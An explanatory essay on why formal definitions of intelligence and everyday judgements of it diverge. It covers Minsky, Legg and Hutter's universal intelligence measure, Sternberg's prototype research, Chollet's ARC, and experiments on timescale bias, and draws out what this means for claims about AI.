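# Why definitions of intelligence and everyday judgements of it come apart, and what this means for claims about AI

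## Two ways of deciding what is intelligent

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn, reason and solve problems, but researchers have never settled on a standard definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some 70 from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. A few proposals are formal definitions, which use stated conditions or formulas to determine whether something is intelligent, or how intelligent it is, without relying on an observer's opinion. Hardly anyone uses these outside research. People instead make everyday judgements, deciding whether a colleague, a crow or a chatbot is intelligent by watching what it does. Definitions and everyday judgements mostly agree about people, but they disagree more about things unlike people, such as natural selection and computer programs, so the difference matters for claims about artificial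 intelligence.

### Minsky's dialogue

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, set out the difficulty in section 7.1 (*Intelligence*) of *The Society of Mind*, his mid-1980s book explaining the mind as a large collection of simple processes. An imaginary critic first asks how anyone can be sure that plants, stones, storms and streams are not intelligent in some way that nobody has yet conceived. Minsky replies that one word should not cover different things unless they are alike in some important way, and that plants and streams do not seem very good at the kinds of problems people think require intelligence.

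The critic asks why solving problems should matter so much, and why not define "intelligence" precisely. Minsky declines to define it precisely because he thinks an author's job is to use words as other people use them. In his book, "intelligence" means only what people usually mean by it, "the ability to solve hard problems".

The critic attacks that phrase by arguing that building the pyramids took a lot of human intelligence, yet coral animals build on an even larger scale, so coral ought to count as intelligent too. Minsky answers that animals of this sort do not solve anything. Each bird flies by using a solution that evolution reached over countless generations of reptiles, not one it discovered itself. A person might find a beaver's dam very hard to design, but beavers build theirs without designing them, by following procedures that their genes built into their brains.

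This reply attributes the problem-solving to the animal's ancestry rather than the animal. The critic then argues that if evolution solved the problems of flight and reef-building, it must be intelligent. Minsky disagrees, because people also use the word "to emphasize swiftness and efficiency". Evolution is so slow that "we don't see it as intelligent", even though it has produced things that human engineers still cannot make. He adds that it is unwise to expect an old, vague word to stand for any definite thing, and better to explain how people use it. He explains that human minds contain processes for solving problems that people consider difficult, and that "intelligence" is the name for whichever of those processes nobody yet understands. The meaning will therefore keep changing as psychology advances. Minsky thinks it should, and compares the concept to "the unexplored regions of Africa",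 which disappear once they are discovered.

Minsky's replies do not form a single account. If intelligence is the ability to solve hard problems, evolution seems to qualify, so he needs a further condition, speed, to exclude it. He takes this condition from the way people talk, which shows how they react to slow things but not whether that reaction is right. Under his closing formula, whether something counts as intelligence depends on what observers know. Suppose psychologists worked out exactly how a chess master chooses a move. The master would still be solving hard problems, but under the formula the skill would no longer be intelligence. The "AI effect", in which people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, is similar. The formula also covers only processes in human minds, so it excludes evolution at any speed and, arguably, a machine that works quite differently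 from a brain.

This need not trouble Minsky, who thought the word "intelligence" was vague anyway. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to say how intelligent an AI system is, because the answer may depend on which of Minsky's replies they have in mind.

### Definition, test and judgement

Part of the confusion comes from treating a definition, a test and a judgement made on sight as the same thing. A definition is an account of what makes something intelligent. A test is a procedure that someone can carry out to get evidence about whether a thing meets the definition. A judgement on sight is an opinion that someone forms by watching a thing or chatting with it for a few minutes, without needing a procedure or a stated definition.

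Legg and Hutter distinguish definition from test most sharply in another paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They propose a formula for the intelligence of any agent, based on its expected success over all computable environments, and state that it is not a practical test because nobody can compute its exact value. They defend this definition by comparing it to the mathematical definition of randomness. A sequence is random, in their sense, when it has no significant regularity and therefore no significantly shorter description. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests, each for a particular kind of pattern. A sequence that passes them all seems random only as far as those tests can detect. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing the tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed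 them all, and it would count as random.

The same thing can happen with intelligence. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests". Legg and Hutter find this less facetious than it looks, but they also describe a machine that would exploit the definition by combining specialised programs for spotting patterns in shapes, predicting number sequences and solving verbal analogies. It might get a respectable IQ score and be next to useless at anything else. Designers of IQ tests could assume that no test-taker was a bundle of such programs, and they never had to state this because it is a safe assumption about humans.

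The Turing test relies on a judgement made on sight, so its outcome varies with the judge. Alan Turing saw how hard intelligence would be to define and in 1950 proposed an imitation game instead, in which a machine counts as intelligent if judges who converse by text with it and with a human cannot tell which is which. Legg and Hutter report that judges have mistaken clearly unintelligent programs for people and, at least once, a person for a program because, as one judge explained, "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". A program may also have to hide its speed at arithmetic and fake typing errors to pass, which suggests that judges respond to humanness at least as much as to intelligence.

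Some definitions of intelligence also depend on speed or on how things appear to an observer. One in Legg and Hutter's collection, from the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, defines intelligence as the power to "rapidly find an adequate solution" in a search space that appears immense "to observers". Barack and Jaegle (2022) point out in *Extended Intelligence* that analyses of intelligence in AI often require behaviour indistinguishable from a human's, or learning at least as fast as a human's. Somebody who calls a system intelligent "by definition" may therefore still be comparing it with humans. Legg and Hutter concede that it is difficult to argue that any one definition is objectively the correct one. They recommend theirs because it is concise, precise and general, which are good reasons for a scientist to adopt it but weaker reasons for telling everyone else that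 they have been using the word wrongly.

### Why a gap is to be expected

The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in 1979 that the concept "intelligent person" is centred on a prototype, an imagined typical or ideal case. Sternberg (1985) reports in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* that, in Neisser's view, people see someone as intelligent to the extent that he or she resembles this prototype. The view belongs with research on everyday categories such as fruit and vehicles. Rosch and Mervis, in *Family Resemblances*, took from Wittgenstein the suggestion that the things a word refers to need not all share a feature, and that overlapping likenesses, like those between members of a family, may be enough.

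An invented example shows why a concept of this kind is hard to define with a list of conditions. Suppose the imagined intelligent person reasons well, speaks well and handles other people well, and observers accept anyone with at least two of these traits. Ann reasons and speaks well, Ben speaks well and is good with people, and Carla reasons well and is good with people. Observers accept all three, but no trait is common to all three, so a definition that requires any one trait excludes one of them. The definition could instead require any two of the three traits. But with ten traits and a minimum of five, there are 252 ways to have exactly five, and real observers presumably give some traits more weight than others. A rule that matched their verdicts would have to copy those weights, so it would describe their judgement and could no longer serve as an independent check on it.

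In 1981, Robert Sternberg and three colleagues published the best-known study of whether people have such prototypes. *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980), an earlier report of the work, describes its three experiments. In the first, the researchers asked people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains to list behaviours characteristic of "intelligence", "academic intelligence", "everyday intelligence" or "unintelligence". In the second, experts on intelligence and laypeople rated the listed behaviours, for example on how characteristic each was of an ideally intelligent person and how important it was in defining the concept. The laypeople also rated their own intelligence and took an IQ test. In the third, laypeople read descriptions of fictitious people and rated how intelligent each was.

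The ratings fell into a clear pattern. Sternberg's team used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together items whose ratings rise and fall together, and found three main factors among the laypeople, which Sternberg lists with examples:

| Factor | Examples of behaviour |
|---|---|
| Practical problem-solving ability | Reasons logically and well; sees all aspects of a problem |
| Verbal ability | Speaks clearly and articulately; converses well |
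| Social competence | Accepts others for what they are; admits mistakes |

The experts' factors were similar. People also appeared to use the same factors to rate themselves and the fictitious people, as Neisser's account predicts. Those who described their own behaviour as closer to the ideal tended to score higher on the IQ test, a relation that Sternberg calls quite strong.

Among people, resemblance to the prototype seems to be a fair guide to what IQ tests measure, although the evidence relies on people's descriptions of themselves. This is probably because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who talks well about a problem can usually reason about it too, so an observer can infer the reasoning from the talk. That inference may not hold for a machine, because its builders may have made it fluent by a method that gives it few other abilities.

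Observers also see very little of what a definition covers. Barack and Jaegle treat intelligence as a disposition, which includes what a system would do under suitable conditions as well as what it has done. A student who is good at mathematics, for example, could solve problems they have never met. An observer who has watched only a handful of performances must guess at these unseen cases, presumably by drawing on a lifetime's experience of other people.

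*What some concepts might not be* raises a serious objection to relying too much on prototypes. It reports experiments that applied the usual rating method to categories with exact definitions, such as odd and even numbers, and people still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others. Graded ratings therefore cannot show that a concept lacks a strict definition, and Sternberg's results do not prove that intelligence lacks one. We can still expect definitions of intelligence and everyday judgements of it to differ, because this requires only the weaker claim that people judge by resemblance when they judge on sight. People can settle whether a number is odd by dividing it by two, but to settle whether a program is intelligent they would first have to choose from Legg and Hutter's 70 definitions.

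Sternberg warns that the agreement he found is culturally limited and that other cultures have quite different prototypes of intelligence. For example, Sternberg and Kaufman observe in *Human Abilities* that many cultures do not share the Western emphasis on quick mental processing. When Minsky reports that "people" use the word "intelligence" to emphasise swiftness, he may be describing how a fairly small part of humanity uses it.

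A further limit, which matters more for machines, is that Sternberg's team asked about intelligent people. Everybody in a supermarket moves at roughly the same pace and answers a question within seconds, so nobody would think to list "acts at about human speed" as a mark of intelligence. The lists contain what separates clever people from less clever ones and omit what nearly all people share. If observers also rely on those shared features when they judge a program or a natural process, a study of this design could not detect it. Neisser's account also concerns the intelligent person, so extending it to machines is plausible but goes beyond what it describes.

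Sternberg separates explicit theories of intelligence, which scientists construct and test against people's performance on tasks, from implicit theories, which people already hold and researchers have to discover. He adds that scientists derive their explicit theories partly from their own implicit ones. The experts' prototype turned out to be much like everybody else's, so even a careful researcher can write down one standard for intelligence and apply another in conversation. Linn (1989), in *Intelligence Measurement Theory and Public Policy*, says that intelligence is both a scientific and a folk concept, and that this often causes confusion.

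### Two kinds of mismatch

A definition of intelligence can include things that few people would call intelligent. Defining it as "the ability to solve hard problems", for example, would include natural selection, which produced wings and eyes. Whether people should call natural selection intelligent is a separate question that depends largely on how speed relates to intelligence.

A definition can also leave out too much. In the survey reported in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), 89% of participants said they had interacted with an AI agent they perceived as socially intelligent. AI researchers often treat social intelligence in machines as a long-term goal, and according to the paper, problems of deployment and governance are likely to arise before any system satisfies robust scientific definitions of it. A strict definition would therefore exclude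 systems that most participants already perceived as socially intelligent. Sternberg's factors make the result less surprising. A chatbot converses well, readily admits mistakes when a user points them out, and is patient with nearly everyone. In a text conversation, these behaviours cover much of verbal ability and social competence, regardless of how well the chatbot solves problems.

Saying that a definition includes or excludes "too much" assumes that the everyday judgement is correct. If the definition is correct instead, the same cases show that observers overlook intelligence in evolution and wrongly attribute it to a chatbot. Either conclusion needs an argument beyond the fact that the definition and the judgement disagree.

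Expertise alone does not seem to have produced a common standard for judging intelligence, since researchers' verdicts on the same systems appear to vary with their aims. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "seeming intelligence" for a user's perception, based on interaction, that a system is intelligent. The researchers who answered its survey were generally sceptical that systems such as ChatGPT were intelligent, though less so about future systems built on similar technology. Those whose stated research goal was to create intelligent systems were more likely to call the existing ones intelligent. The goal could influence the judgement, or people who already think the technology is intelligent could be drawn to the goal. The respondents were judging systems from 2025 or earlier, which were much weaker than those of late 2026,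 so the overall level of scepticism may have changed.

Everyday judgements of intelligence have consequences even when nobody can defend them. Sternberg (2000), in *The Concept of Intelligence*, notes that job interviewers rely on their implicit theories of intelligence when they hire, as do parents when they decide what their children are ready for. People probably also rely on such theories when they decide how far to trust an AI system or how much to fear one.

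### Quick, responsive and dominant

According to one argument, both kinds of mismatch arise because people judge intelligence mainly by speed, responsiveness or dominance, and this distorts their view of AI. People give evolution no credit for intelligence because it is slow and doesn't respond to anyone, but they give a chatbot a great deal because it replies within seconds and to the point. They also give a program credit for defeating a world champion at a board game, regardless of what else it can do. The distortion could lead people to give too much credit to a fluent system, or too little to a capable one that works slowly and out of sight.

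The argument depends on the psychological claim that these cues sway people more than, say, the quality of the reasoning does. It also depends on the conceptual claim that the cues are not part of intelligence, because if they were, relying on them would not distort people's judgement. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. Minsky comes close to doing so when he treats speed as part of what people mean by "intelligence".

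Sternberg's findings only partly fit the psychological claim. Conversing well is a form of responsiveness, but logical reasoning need not be quick, and people who admit their mistakes and accept others as they are do not sound especially dominant. But the traits people list may not be the ones that affect their judgements. Finding out which ones do requires experiments that change one cue, such as the speed of a reply, and hold everything else fixed.

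## How formal definitions work and what they leave out

To show that a cue such as speed misleads people, a researcher needs a standard of intelligence that does not depend on that cue. Formal definitions are meant to provide one. Legg and Hutter begin *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), a short first version of their theory, by remarking that "most of us think that we recognise intelligence when we see it". They consider such judgements subjective and imprecise, and want a measure that also works for a monkey or a new learning algorithm.

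### From 70 definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter based their measure on definitions they had collected, about half of which come from psychologists. One psychologist, W. F. Dearborn, called intelligence "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and another, W. V. Bingham, called it an organism's ability "to solve new problems". The definitions repeatedly describe intelligence as belonging to an individual that interacts with an environment, as related to success at some goal, and as dependent on how well the individual adapts to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter combined these ideas in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

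Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't mention any mental faculty. They regard reasoning, planning and memory as means to success, and they allow that some agents might succeed by means that humans lack. They also reject definitions that only replace one question with another. Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" leaves abstract thinking undefined, and a definition based on possessing knowledge raises the question of whether a library is intelligent.

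The final sentence leaves out some of what the collected definitions contain, including speed. One psychologist in the collection lists "quickness or alertness in response" among the marks of intelligence, and a statement signed by 52 experts includes the ability to "learn quickly". The sentence also reflects a choice of sources. *Universal Intelligence* starts from ten definitions that Legg and Hutter picked because they thought these took a similar perspective. The sentence is a fair summary of one common view of intelligence, but not everybody in the collection held that view.

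### The formula

To make the sentence exact, Legg and Hutter imagine an agent that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The reward takes the place of a stated goal, so the method works for a machine that may not understand language. Trainers do the same when they give a dog a treat for getting a trick right.

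In one of their examples, somebody tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to keep guessing one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess. Almost any game, puzzle or test fits the same scheme.

The formula for an agent's universal intelligence is:

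Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of signals.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a similar rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- Σ (sigma) means that one adds up the results for every environment in a very large set, which contains all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
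- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed general-purpose computer, the "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

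A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long irregular string has high complexity because even the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the string itself.

The weights are necessary because infinitely many environments cannot have equal shares of a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. A sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which count most towards its score.

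Formal definitions reward success only on average. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. For the first twelve, "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. Any intelligent player therefore says "Yes" to the thirteenth, but this time the stranger shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who has not spotted the pattern might say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider "Yes" the intelligent answer, so they cannot equate intelligence with success on a single occasion. An observer who saw only the thirteenth round would presumably think the survivor was the more intelligent player.

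The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An environment with a very intricate structure would still be easy if it gave the full reward whatever the agent did. The weighting also differs from Minsky's definition of intelligence as the "ability to solve hard problems", since success in a very complex environment adds almost nothing to the score.

### A worked example

Suppose, unrealistically, that only three environments mattered, and that their shortest programs were 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Specialist A gets the full reward in one of them, X, and nothing in the other two, while generalist B gets half the reward in all three.

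| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 bit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Y | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Z | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.4375 |

A scores higher, although it is useless in two out of three environments. The formula covers a wide range of environments but does not guarantee a higher score for the agent that does well in more of them.

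A different reference machine could swap the weights of X and Z, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. A's total would then fall to 0.125, while B's would stay at 0.4375 because B does equally well everywhere. B would now lead, even though neither agent had changed.

Finally, if B ran a million times slower, a move that used to take one second would take more than eleven days. B's score would still be 0.4375, because the environment sends the next observation only after B moves. Legg and Hutter mention this turn-taking only to say that it is "not a serious restriction", but anyone watching B would see a machine that appears to do nothing for days at a time.

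The formula penalises an agent that needs many moves to learn. In one of Legg and Hutter's sample environments, an agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one, and the available reward halves each cycle, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on. An agent that collects every reward from the fourth cycle onwards gets 1/8 in total, whereas one that starts only at the eleventh gets about 1/1000. Legg and Hutter describe this as a kind of data efficiency. An agent can therefore be quick in their sense, because it learns from few examples, even if it takes an extremely long time to do so.

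### What the formula leaves out, and why

Besides time, the formula takes no account of how much computing an agent uses, how it works inside or whether it resembles a human. Legg and Hutter left these out on purpose.

Several AI researchers in Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions include limited resources in the definition. Ray Kurzweil describes intelligence as using limited resources, "including time", to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter call such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if every possible agent has limited resources, the definition need not mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to say that the machines built with it were not intelligent because they used too much computation. They also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a human. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent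 than the human because its brain is smaller. The example is a good argument for ignoring the size of the machinery, but a less convincing one for ignoring time, since a slow agent may also achieve less outside a turn-based game.

Legg and Hutter describe their approach as "unabashedly functional", meaning that they judge a system by its performance and not by its inner workings. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who answers messages in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding affects performance anywhere, their formula already measures it, and if it doesn't, it is irrelevant to their stated purpose of building powerful and flexible machines. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and free will, and they would accept even a gigantic table of ready-made answers as intelligent. Their reply gives no reason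 to adopt the definition to somebody who wants to know whether a machine understands its users.

Legg and Hutter ignore likeness to humans because they want one scale for people, dogs, flies and robots. Much of the human brain specialises in handling signals from human senses, and they admit they do not know how well a person would do across all computable environments. Humans might therefore not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, and most people would probably take such a ranking as evidence against the formula.

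Legg and Hutter also rely on such intuitions. To support their formula, they show that it ranks four agents in the order they say one would intuitively expect. From lowest to highest, these are an agent that acts at random, one that keeps a simple table of which actions have brought rewards, one that remembers two steps back, and one that also looks two steps ahead. Their definition is meant to improve on everyday judgement, but part of its support comes from agreeing with that judgement in easy cases.

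No program can compute the exact score, because none can find the shortest program for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) explains that the measure is only "asymptotically computable", which means roughly that a calculation can approach the true value but never establish how close it is. A practical test has to run the agent in a sample of environments and estimate the score from the results.

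### Dependence on the reference machine

Swapping the weights in the worked example points to a serious problem. The choice of machine hardly matters when researchers measure the complexity of a single string. If one machine can imitate another using a 100-bit translation program, switching from the second to the first adds at most 100 bits to the complexity of any string, which is negligible for a string whose shortest program is a billion bits long. But the weights in the formula are powers of two, so a 100-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10^30.

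Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that changing the reference machine could make two agents swap ranks, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) how large the effect can be. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, calculates how probable each is given the agent's experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but by construction it has the highest possible universal intelligence, as long as AIXI and the formula use the same reference machine.

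A short proof shows that this proviso matters. Whatever action AIXI takes first, there is an environment that gives no reward, ever, to an agent that starts with that action, and full reward forever to an agent that starts with any other. If the weights are chosen so that this environment has 99.9% of the total, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. The environment is contrived, but a computer could simulate it, so it belongs in the sum.

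Conversely, Leike and Hutter prove that any rule of behaviour a computer can follow, even "do nothing", can score as close to the maximum as one likes under some choice of weights. They do this by giving most of the weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule but gives no reward ever again once the agent disobeys.

Leike and Hutter show that no agent does better than another in some environments and at least as well in all the rest. If two agents act differently in the same situation, then for each agent there is an environment that rewards its choice forever and punishes the other's. Any ranking of agents therefore depends on the weights given to the environments.

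Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contrasts this with pure prediction, where changing the reference machine alters the number of errors only by a constant. The difference arises because a sequence predictor learns the right answer after every guess, so it can recover from bad initial assumptions, while an agent learns only about the actions it tries. If an agent starts out convinced that leaving a certain path means disaster, it may never leave and so never discover its mistake.

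Banning contrived reference machines would require a general test of naturalness. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they had no such test. They report that Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily universal machines simulate one another, and that the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Requiring the reference machine to have a short translation program for some approved machine leaves open which machine to approve.

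The formula can still be used despite these results, since one can state a reference machine and compare agents relative to it. But the results weaken Legg and Hutter's claim that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria", because someone has to choose the machine, and that choice amounts to deciding which environments matter most. The preference for simple environments can also be disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

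### Chollet's measure: skill and how a system came by it

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, so it has no single absolute scale. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. A fit person can climb mountains, swim across lakes and play basketball, but would die at once on the surface of Venus. Human thinking, like human fitness, is general only within limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest known rules of thumb. Chollet proposes measuring intelligence on tasks that matter to humans, which openly makes likeness to humans part of the measure again.

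Chollet also suggests why people do not call evolution or markets intelligent, although such systems can match widely accepted definitions of intelligence. He thinks they "aren't sufficiently human-like". Minsky's competing explanation is that evolution is too slow, and Chollet cites no experiment that would decide between the two.

His main objection is to measures based only on performance, because developers can give a system any amount of skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. As an extreme case, he describes a program that stores a huge number of game situations, each with a good response, and handles a new situation by using the response stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could master any video game, but it would understand nothing beyond them. OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of the video game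 Dota 2, beat top human players, but within days of its public release ordinary players had found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet also explains why we can infer more about a person's other abilities from skill at one task than we can about a machine's. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have a general ability to learn. When an engineer writes a program that solves one kind of IQ puzzle, Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineer and considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper that record a proof.

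Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, the rate at which a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skill. Without its technical details, his formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

He measures the last three quantities against the shortest program that solves the task well enough. "Priors" are the share of that program the system starts with. "Experience" is the relevant new information the system receives during training. "Generalisation difficulty" is the share still missing from the system's starting state and the simplest program that handles the training examples, combined. The full formula also averages over possible courses of training, counting only those that end in sufficient skill.

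Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task. The first has priors of 0.1, experience of 0.3 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Its score is the difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience, which is 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The second has priors of 0.9, experience of 0.05 and a difficulty of 0.05, so it scores about 0.05. An observer who saw only the finished performances could not tell the systems apart, but the first scores roughly thirty times as high. A system that contained the whole solution from the start would face no generalisation difficulty and score zero, however well it performed.

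Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet leaves time out of his definition. He lists time, computation, energy and risk as forms of efficiency that others might add for particular uses. His quantities also depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either.

Chollet created a set of puzzles for practical testing, called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only basic notions of objects, numbers, shapes and goals that he takes to be close to innate in humans. He kept some of the puzzles secret so that developers could not prepare for them.

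*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the latest version, replaces the puzzles with unfamiliar interactive environments. It scores "action efficiency", the number of moves a system needs to solve an environment on first meeting it, compared with humans. A system could think for an hour before every move without lowering its score. Legg and Hutter's formula, which Chollet opposed on other grounds, also counts moves rather than time.

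*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and treats this as support for Chollet's approach. But the figure comes from an analysis of cost and performance, while Chollet's formula counts information, so an expensive system could still be an efficient learner in his sense.

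Critics accept that efficient learning is related to intelligence but doubt that intelligence consists of nothing else. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) calls it a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares the definitions behind claims about AGI, warns that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. Chollet himself says that he offers a definition useful for research, not the "one true" definition.

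### A chess engine, a thermostat and a language model

The table shows how far each measure departs from everyday judgement when applied to familiar machines. Legg and Hutter discuss the chess engine, using IBM's Deep Blue as their example, and Chollet also discusses chess engines. The other entries extend their reasoning to other machines.

| System | Universal intelligence | Skill-acquisition efficiency |
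|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Very low: superb in one complicated environment, poor elsewhere | Zero or close to it: its builders supplied the solution |
| Thermostat | Very low: one fixed rule | Zero: it acquires no skill |
| Language model | Unknown, probably much higher: it can act in many environments | Depends on the task: high only where training did not supply the answer |

Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a simple agent that keeps a table of which actions have worked, because that agent can exploit elementary patterns almost anywhere. Their formula may also rank Deep Blue below a thermostat. Suppose the shortest program for a thermostat's environment is 100 bits long and the shortest for chess is 1,000. Perfect chess would then carry 2^900 times less weight than perfect heating control, and the ranking of the two machines would depend almost entirely on how each happened to behave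 in simple environments that its designers never considered. By Chollet's measure, both machines score roughly zero. Few people who watched Deep Blue defeat the world champion in 1997 would have accepted either result.

Chollet's fraction is harder to apply to the language model because one must first decide what the system is. The relevant training text counts as experience if the system is the untrained network together with its training method, and as priors if it is the finished model. Either way, the text goes in the denominator, but only to the extent that it bears on the task. A model therefore scores low for answering a medical question from its training text, and higher for working out an unfamiliar puzzle from three examples.

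*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that a system can surpass educated adults on tasks that depend on knowledge and still do very badly on new reasoning problems. It cites the second version of ARC, on which the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the secret puzzles, although humans find them easy. That result predates the models of 2026, but the distinction between knowing an answer and working it out does not depend on it. Somebody who chats with a model usually cannot tell which it has done, because the answers are fluent in both cases.

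### Two recent definitions

Image generators and similar systems are hard to fit into Legg and Hutter's framework because they have no obvious environment, goal or reward. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) tries to include them by defining intelligence as the ability to generate new examples of a concept from given ones. A system passes if a chosen set of judges, human or automatic, cannot distinguish its examples from the originals beyond a small tolerance. For instance, if a program produces pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, and the judges cannot reliably tell them from genuine ones, the program is by this definition intelligent with respect to that concept.

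Ng separates this ability from learning. A language model with fixed parameters can no longer learn, but it still counts as intelligent in any domain where its answers are consistently right. Ng treats learning efficiency, the basis of Chollet's definition, as a different dimension. Ng's definition is extremely broad. He accepts a species producing offspring as a valid expression of intelligence, so the coral animals that Minsky refused to call intelligent would qualify.

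Whether a program counts as intelligent also depends heavily on the judges. Its pictures may fool casual viewers but not professional animators, so it would meet the definition with the first group as judges but not with the second. Ng observes that the Turing test is a special case of the definition in which the judges are people and the concept is human conversation. Everyday judgement can therefore become part of a formal definition if the chosen judges are ordinary observers.

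Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, addresses the separate problem that existing definitions are too centred on humans to compare people and AI fairly. Chen assesses six kinds of definition, including reward maximisation and learning efficiency, and finds the ability to predict the most promising. But prediction alone does not explain how a forecast leads to useful behaviour. Someone who correctly foresees rain but leaves the umbrella at home gains nothing from the forecast. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

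The addition is sensible but brings back a problem that Legg and Hutter solved by stipulating a reward. It is clear what it means for a person to benefit from a forecast, but much less clear for a language model unless somebody first decides what counts as good for it. Chen's definition also seems to treat slowness differently from Legg and Hutter's, in which the environment pauses until the agent acts. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is worthless if it takes a week to compute, so generalist B, slowed a millionfold, would presumably lose much of its intelligence by Chen's standard.

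## Whether speed is a sign of intelligence, a part of it, or neither

Anyone who had to wait eleven days for generalist B's next move would probably think it stupid or broken, whatever its score under Legg and Hutter's formula. Quickness may be a sign of intelligence as fever is a sign of infection, a generally useful clue but separate from what it indicates. It may instead be part of intelligence, in which case the formula omits some of what it is meant to measure. Or it may be neither, and people may simply like things that move at their own pace. Psychologists have tested how speed affects observers, while philosophers and computer scientists have argued about whether speed is part of the concept of intelligence.

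### Four experiments on movement and mind

Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007), in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, gave the name "timescale bias" to the tendency to see more mind in things that move at about human speed than in slower or faster ones. They expected the ratings in their experiments to peak at human speed, an idea they took partly from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If people simply equated speed with intelligence, the ratings would instead rise steadily with speed.

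In the first study, 240 students and pedestrians rated how fast various things move and how far each appears to have a mind. The 22 things included hummingbirds, houseflies, sloths, sunflowers and rocks, and each person rated ten or eleven of them by marking a 115-millimetre line. The average mind rating was 108 for humans, 32 for Venus flytraps and 6 for rocks. The further a thing's perceived speed was from a human's, the less mind people saw in it, with average correlations between −0.44 and −0.63 in the three groups of participants.

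Rocks and plants alone could produce much of that correlation, since they hardly move and people have other reasons to think them mindless. But among nonhuman animals, how close an animal's speed was to a human's still predicted its rating, while brain weight did not. Even this result is hard to interpret, because people know more about dogs and turtles than how fast they move.

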